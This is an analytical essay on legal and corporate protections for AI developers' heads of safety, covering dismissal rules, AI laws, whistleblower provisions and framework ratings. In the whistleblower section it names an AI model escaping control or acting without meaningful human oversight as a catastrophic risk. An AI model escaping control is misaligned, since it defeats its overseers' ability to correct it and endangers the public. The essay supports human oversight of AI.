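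Katz (2026), in *From Watchdogs to 'Lapdogs'*, reported in August that the government was getting less oversight, citing cancelled reports and deleted web pages as well as the dismissals. At the Interior Department, an acting head has run the inspector general's office since Trump dismissed her predecessor. Common Dreams' *'A Fake and Fraudulent Watchdog'* relays a report that the administration has also placed a political ally there. Most of the people quoted in that article are opponents of the president or lost their jobs because of him, and the office declined to comment.

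Maurene Comey, a federal prosecutor, did much better in court. The Justice Department dismissed her by email in July 2025 without giving a reason. Furman (2026), in *Comey v. United States Department of Justice*, explains that the law allowed the government to remove her only for cause, and only after notice and a chance to reply. In October 2026 he ruled her dismissal unlawful, reinstated her retroactively and awarded her back pay up to the day she took another job (CBS News' *Maurene Comey, James Comey's daughter, was unlawfully fired, judge rules*). Another federal judge reached a similar conclusion about an official at FEMA, the disaster agency. Baker, Bednar and Wildermuth (2026), in *Inferior Officers Protections Post-Slaughter*, agree with that ruling but expect the question to reach the Supreme Court soon.

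Comey had a right to keep her job unless the government could show cause, but the law on inspectors general only required the president to notify Congress before removing them. A president who skips that notice deprives Congress of information, and the dismissed inspector general gets little remedy from a court.

The constitutional dispute concerns the powers of the president, so it doesn't apply to AI developers, but the problem with remedies does. Suppose a developer promises to tell its board's safety committee 30 days before it dismisses the head of safety. If it breaks the promise and the dismissal still stands, the chief executive has lost very little. The promise would be much stronger if the dismissal took effect only after the committee received the notice and the reasons.

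### One dismissal under five sets of rules

Suppose the chief executive of a listed AI developer decides on Monday 1 March 2027 to dismiss the head of safety, who advised in February against releasing a model due out on 15 March. He tells staff that she is leaving as part of a reorganisation. The table shows what would happen if each set of rules applied to AI developers, with a safety regulator in place of the banking regulator.

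| Rules | What must happen before she goes | What outsiders learn, and when |
|---|---|---|
| None of the five | Nothing | Whatever she or a journalist makes public, if anything |
| Basel principles | The board or its risk committee approves | The public learns that the company removed her, and the regulator hears why. The principles set no deadline for either |
| GDPR, Article 38(3) | The company needs a reason unrelated to her doing her job | If she sues, a court examines the reason, possibly years later |
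| Senior Managers Regime | Nothing | The regulator hears by 10 March, and a public register then shows that she has left. Her successor and next employer learn more |
| Form 8-K, Item 5.02 | Nothing | Nothing about her, unless she is also a director or a listed executive |
| Inspector general rules | Congress receives detailed reasons 30 days ahead, so she stays until 31 March | Legislators know the reasons on 1 March and can publish them |

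The release date makes some of these rules far more useful than others. If her case took as long as X-FAB's, a court would rule in September 2032 on why she lost her job. Under the inspector general rules, legislators would have two weeks to ask about her February advice, and she would still be head of safety on the day of the release.

Applied to an AI developer, the Basel principles would call for the board to approve a safety lead's dismissal. If the directors asked to see her recent advice before approving it, they would learn of any objection she had made to a planned model in time to delay its release. Their approval would be a formality if they accepted "reorganisation" as the reason without checking.

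Item 5.02 could still matter indirectly, although the form never mentions heads of safety. If a director resigned on 1 March in protest at the dismissal and told the chief executive why, the company would have to describe the disagreement by Friday 5 March. Investors and journalists would then know about the dispute ten days before the release.

### Weak officers and decisions made elsewhere

Critics worry that protecting officers from dismissal keeps poor performers in their jobs. A head of safety who misses obvious dangers is probably worse than having no head of safety, because colleagues will assume that someone competent has checked. X-FAB spent years in court over an officer that a public authority had wanted it to replace. An AI developer could hardly wait that long, since an expert's knowledge of models can go out of date within months.

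Good rules can limit the risk that protection keeps weak officers in their jobs. According to Mondaq, the Court of Justice has said that countries must not protect an officer who lacks the necessary skills or fails to do the job properly. The Basel principles don't require cause for removal, so a bank can replace a weak risk officer as soon as its board agrees. Fixed terms would also help if someone other than the chief executive decides whether to renew them.

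Another objection is that a chief executive who wants someone gone will press the board to approve the removal. A writer at Corporate Compliance Insights considers this objection for compliance officers and replies that an audit committee still adds a layer of protection from the executives the officer may be investigating. That is fair, but the value of this layer depends on the directors, and at OpenAI most of those who could protect a safety lead also sit on the company's board.

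The objection that protecting officers drives the real decisions elsewhere is harder to answer. An executive who can't remove an officer can stop inviting her to meetings, or settle matters with a friendlier adviser before she hears of them. Her tenure would then look impressive even though she had lost her influence. The Basel Committee tries to prevent this by giving risk officers access to all necessary information and letting them meet the board without executives present, but officers can't demand documents they don't know exist.

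A head of safety needs formal power over releases as well as job security. If a developer can't release a model without her consent, the chief executive has to involve her or openly break a rule, which the board can then question him about. But approving a release may make her reluctant to criticise it later. Some banks have noticed this problem with loans, so they let risk officers veto loans but not approve them. A head of safety with only a veto would find it easier to admit that a model already released was dangerous.

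## What AI laws and company policies require

No AI law adopted by late 2026 requires an AI developer to notify anyone merely because it has replaced its head of safety. Other rules require slightly more disclosure about directors. Anthropic must report a director's exit on Form 8-K, and OpenAI has agreed to notify Delaware of significant changes in its governance.

The AI laws mostly require developers to write down how they manage risk. A change of personnel matters legally if it alters what the developer has written or makes it untrue.

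| Instrument | Start | What replacing the head of safety can trigger | Who learns of it | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 | An updated framework, if responsibilities change | The EU's AI Office, within five business days | 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California SB 53 | January 2026 | An updated framework with reasons, if the change is material | The public, within 30 days | $1 million per violation |
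| New York RAISE Act | January 2027 | Much the same as in California | The public | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Illinois SB 315 | January 2027, with frameworks and audits from January 2028 | The same as in California, plus comment in a yearly audit | The public and two state authorities | $1 million, then $3 million |
| White House accord | Signed September 2026 | Nothing | Nobody | None |

### The EU wants a safety executive who does not run research

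The EU's AI Act requires companies with the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, which are large-scale harms the models could cause. Developers can comply by following the EU's code of practice or by other means, as the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code. xAI signed only the code's chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

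That chapter, which the institute reproduces in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, comes closer than any other AI rule to describing who should hold which post. It divides responsibility for systemic risk into four jobs:

- Oversight belongs to a committee of the board or another independent body.
- Ownership belongs to the executives who run research or product development. They manage the risks that their own work creates.
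- Support and monitoring belongs to a different executive, such as a chief risk officer, who must not also run research or products.
- Assurance belongs to someone such as the head of internal audit, who tells the board whether the arrangements are good enough.

A developer that follows this model is presumed to comply. One that organises itself differently may still comply, but has to show that its division of responsibilities is clear and suitable.

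OpenAI's merger of safety with research does not fit the model well. Mia Glaese is responsible for both, so under the model she could own the risks but could not be the executive who monitors them. Saachi Jain, the head of safety, reports to her. OpenAI may have given the monitoring job to another executive, but if so, it has not widely publicized who that is.

A signatory must describe in its framework how it has allocated these responsibilities. If it abolishes the monitoring job or moves the job to another department, it must update the framework and record how and why. It must give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of confirming the update. But if the framework mentions only the post and not the person who holds it, a new person can take over without an update.

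The code is less clear about vacancies. Signatories must reassess their framework when they have reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined it or their compliance with it. An empty monitoring post could qualify, but the code's examples are about new training methods, incidents and changing risks, so a developer could argue that a gap of a few months between two executives doesn't count.

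Two other duties in the chapter could reveal more than a notice of departure. Before releasing a model, a signatory must explain to the AI Office how it decided to go ahead. Its board or top management must also monitor whether the people responsible for risk have enough staff, money, information and computing power. OpenAI's Superalignment team reportedly had trouble getting enough computing power.

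The European Commission has had the power to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. For a company with yearly revenue of $40 billion, a 3% fine would be $1.2 billion.

### California and New York hold developers to what they write

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes it as a milder successor to SB 1047, which the governor vetoed. SB 53's main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model using more than 10^26 computing operations.

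*California SB 53 September 2025* (AGORA, 2025) requires these developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The framework must cover ten subjects, including "internal governance practices". But the law's full text does not require a developer to name a responsible officer, give that officer any power or fill the post if it becomes vacant.

The law can still give legal force to a post that the developer creates itself. Suppose its framework requires the head of safety to approve every release. If she leaves in March and the company releases a model in April without anyone's approval, it has broken its framework, and the attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million. To avoid this, the company can appoint a successor or remove the requirement, but if it removes the requirement, it must publish the revised framework and its reasons for the change within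 30 days.

SB 53 gives companies a reason to be vague, because a developer whose framework promises only "appropriate governance" avoids the liability that detailed commitments may create. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) acknowledges this risk but argues that exposure to liability is the accountability that frameworks are meant to provide. The paper also notes that it remains unclear what would count as a violation.

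It may be unclear which document a developer has to follow. Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025, just before SB 53 took effect. Stelling and colleagues, however, considered Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy more comprehensive. OpenAI also has a Frontier Governance Framework for legal purposes, alongside its better-known Preparedness Framework. A promise that appears only in the better-known policy may be harder to enforce.

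SB 53 also forbids developers from making materially false or misleading statements about how they manage catastrophic risk. A company could break this rule if it dismissed its head of safety, left the post empty and claimed its oversight had become stronger. It would have a defence if it made the claim in good faith and the claim was reasonable at the time.

New York's RAISE Act applies from 1 January 2027. DLA Piper (2026) describes the New York, California and Illinois laws as very similar, except that only Illinois requires audits. Two other California bills, SB 813 and AB 1405, concern the outside organisations that would certify or audit AI systems, not who holds safety posts inside a developer.

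### Illinois will send in an auditor

Illinois's governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026 (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026). The state House had passed it by 110 votes to none (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026). The law is the first in the United States to require large AI developers to hire independent auditors (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026).

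From 2028, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires an auditor to check each year whether the developer has substantially complied with the law's rules on frameworks and reports. The auditor must also assess the developer's internal controls, including its "designation and empowerment of senior personnel" responsible for them. Of the three American AI laws discussed here, only this one requires an outsider to examine whether safety leaders have real authority. An auditor could report, for example, that the head of safety has the right to delay a release but has never received test results early enough to use that right.

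The developer has 30 days after receiving the report to publish a summary and a redacted copy, and must send the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. The developer may remove trade secrets and details that would endanger security, but must describe the kind of information removed and why.

Yearly audits could miss changes between visits. Suppose an auditor finds in March 2028 that the head of safety has the power to hold back a model, and the chief executive removes that power in April. If the framework mentions the power, the company must publish the change within 30 days. Otherwise the public may not learn of it until the spring of 2029, and the company could have released several models by then.

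A developer must have an auditor, which it chooses and pays, and the law doesn't stop it from hiring a different one after an unfavourable report. However, neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the payment can't depend on the findings.

Illinois also requires large developers to file a disclosure statement from January 2027 that lists three people the state can contact. A developer that doesn't file again when this information changes materially could have to pay a penalty of $1,000 a day. This is the closest any of these laws comes to requiring developers to report personnel changes, but it only covers the listed contacts. They could all be lawyers, and the state does not publish their names.

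These fines, like those California is seeking over the Hugging Face attack, are small for the largest developers. An attorney general's investigation would probably worry a developer more, because it could expose internal records.

### Whom safety staff can warn

Whistleblower law can protect a safety lead even if no one is required to report her departure. SB 53 covers employees who assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They may warn the attorney general, a federal authority, a person with authority over them, or a colleague in a similar role who can investigate or correct the problem. A developer may not punish them for doing so or forbid it by contract.

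The employee needs reasonable cause to believe either that the developer has broken the law or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. A risk is catastrophic only if a single incident threatens to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or to cause more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight, or a model that escapes control. A warning that a chatbot makes some users emotionally dependent would not qualify unless the company had also broken the law, though California's general whistleblower law might apply.

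SB 53 gives employees more help once a case reaches court. If a head of safety warns her chief executive in February that a model could escape control, and he dismisses her in March, she has to show that her warning probably contributed to the dismissal. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed her anyway for legitimate reasons. If she wins, the court can order the company to pay her legal fees.

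She might get help sooner than the data protection officers in Germany, who waited years. A judge can issue a temporary order once she shows reasonable cause to believe that the company broke the law, and an appeal doesn't suspend the order. The judge also has to consider whether the dismissal would frighten other staff into silence.

OpenAI's dismissal of three researchers in October 2026 shows some of the limits of SB 53's protections. The law's list of protected disclosures does not include talking to METR or Redwood Research, even if doing so helps safety. Mikita Balesni's discussion with a board member is more likely to qualify, because a director arguably has authority over employees. But he would still have to show that he reported a danger the law covers and that his report contributed to his dismissal. He would lose if OpenAI could prove that it dismissed him for mishandling confidential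 information.

SB 53 also gives worried staff a way to reach the board. Large developers must let staff report dangers anonymously and must update them monthly on the investigation. At least once a quarter, the company must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except any whom a report accuses. Under these rules, a chief executive would find it harder to hide a safety problem from the directors than to dismiss the person who raised it.

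Illinois has similar rules, but its act does not itself let employees sue. The same bill amended the state's general Whistleblower Act to forbid retaliation against people who report violations in good faith, so an employee would probably rely on that law instead.

The EU's code defines retaliation more broadly, to include demotion, bad performance reviews and a hostile workplace as well as dismissal. But it lists the absence of retaliation only as an example of a healthy risk culture. The experts who led the chapter's drafting wrote in July 2025 that legal protection for whistleblowers still had gaps, and asked the AI Office to set up its own reporting channel.

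### The White House accord

The leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the voluntary, one-page White House accord, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). Each company promised controls on its models, an internal team to check the controls, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee to receive their reports.

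The White House's four-point AI accord commits each company to "empower an internal team", but the text quoted at length in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) does not describe the team's powers. A company could meet the commitment with a team that can report a faulty control but can't delay a release until the control is fixed. It could also replace the whole team without telling the government.

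The board committee could be more valuable, because the team and the outside auditor would both report to it. If a chief executive dismissed the head of the team, the directors would still hear from the auditor. The committee's value depends largely on what "independent" means. At Meta, a director with no job at the company would still need Mark Zuckerberg's votes to be elected.

The accord also leaves each company to find its own auditor. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the agreement does not create a common government-appointed auditor or a single testing method. The signatories plan to agree on standards among themselves.

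Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force on 4 October to coordinate federal policy. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), it has 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI, which would put the deadline at about 1 February 2027. The report could recommend turning the accord into law, which the accord mentions as a possibility. Until then, a company that broke its promises would face embarrassment and perhaps claims that it had misled investors or customers.

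### What developers' own policies promise

Stelling and colleagues at the research organisation SaferAI compared the safety frameworks of 12 developers. They graded each framework against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in fields such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. On each criterion, a framework could score from 0%, for no mention, to 100%, for the highest possible standard. The researchers weighted the criteria by importance and gave equal weight to four areas, including governance. For governance, one researcher proposed the scores and two others reviewed them.

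The median governance score was 20%. Anthropic scored highest at 49%, followed by the Emirati company G42 at 38% and OpenAI at 35%. The study discloses that SaferAI helped write G42's framework, so G42's score warrants some caution. A developer that matched the best practice in the group on every criterion would have scored 75%, so most could improve considerably by adopting existing practices.

The median company scored zero on whether its framework provides for a dedicated executive risk officer. Anthropic scored 75%, and G42, Cohere and Microsoft each scored 25% for mentioning a related role without describing it in detail. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero on internal audit.

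The table compares the five developers whose safety leadership attracts most attention.

| Developer | Governance score | Dedicated risk executive | Appointment and removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 49% | Responsible Scaling Officer, who decides with the chief executive | No rule in the policy's governance section |
| OpenAI | 35% | None, but a Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations | The chief executive appoints the group's members for one-year terms |
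| xAI | 16% | None described | None |
| Meta | 15% | None described | None |
| Google DeepMind | 12% | None described | None |

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI appears to have published a deadline for filling an empty post or a requirement to explain a removal. The other three developers have no such post in the frameworks that the study graded.

Anthropic scored highly in the study for its risk officer because it described the post well. But this kind of assessment can miss the officer's other duties. Jared Kaplan held the post while also leading much of the company's research, a combination that the EU's model would not allow.

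The study grades written text, so a developer could replace its risk officer repeatedly and keep its score. A company would score well for a detailed framework even if it ignored that framework, and badly for a short one even if its internal checks were strong. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge this problem and give the example of Grok 4, for which xAI omitted test results that its framework had committed it to share.

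The scores are also going out of date. The researchers graded Anthropic's policy as it stood in May 2025. Since then, the company has dropped its pledge to pause and given its trust the right to request outside reviews. These changes could move its score in opposite directions.

Ratings that cover more than frameworks can rank companies differently. The study gave Meta 21% overall and Google DeepMind 20%, while AI Lab Watch, another rating project, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta only 5%. The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, which uses 33 indicators in six areas, also put Google DeepMind ahead. Both ratings include evidence such as published research and model reports. The governance criteria are a better guide to whether a safety lead has any formal protection, because a company can publish excellent research and still let its chief executive dismiss her at will.

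### Who can remove an embedded evaluator

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to admit outside evaluators. These evaluators could make a change of safety lead less damaging, because they would already know the old lead's concerns and could see whether the new lead addressed them. Both companies have since agreed to admit METR, and OpenAI has added three other organisations.

Each developer chooses its own evaluators and agrees on their tasks with them. Nobody outside the company is known to have a right to approve the choice or to object if the developer ends the arrangement. OpenAI may never need to dismiss the team from Apollo, because the team's placement lasts four months and OpenAI can decline to renew it. An evaluator that hopes to return therefore has some reason to be less critical of the developer.

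Evaluators, however, depend on their reputation for independence, and Apollo has the right to publish, so it could criticise OpenAI and leave. If OpenAI then replaced it with a friendlier organisation, journalists would probably notice. This check works best for well-known evaluators whose findings the public can understand.

The law does little to protect embedded evaluators. The EU's code forbids signatories from retaliating against independent evaluators who test models already on the market and follow certain rules. Signatories also normally can't delay publication of these evaluators' findings by more than 30 business days. But embedded evaluators may spend much of their time on unreleased models and a company's internal practices, which this part of the code doesn't clearly cover. Illinois requires a yearly audit, but a developer could satisfy that law by hiring an accounting firm and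 stop hosting embedded evaluators.

A developer could better protect its evaluators from dismissal by letting the board's safety committee appoint them, receive their reports directly and decide whether to renew their contracts. The chief executive could not then end an awkward investigation alone. OpenAI's safety committee has members with the expertise to choose good evaluators, but the company has not announced this role for it.
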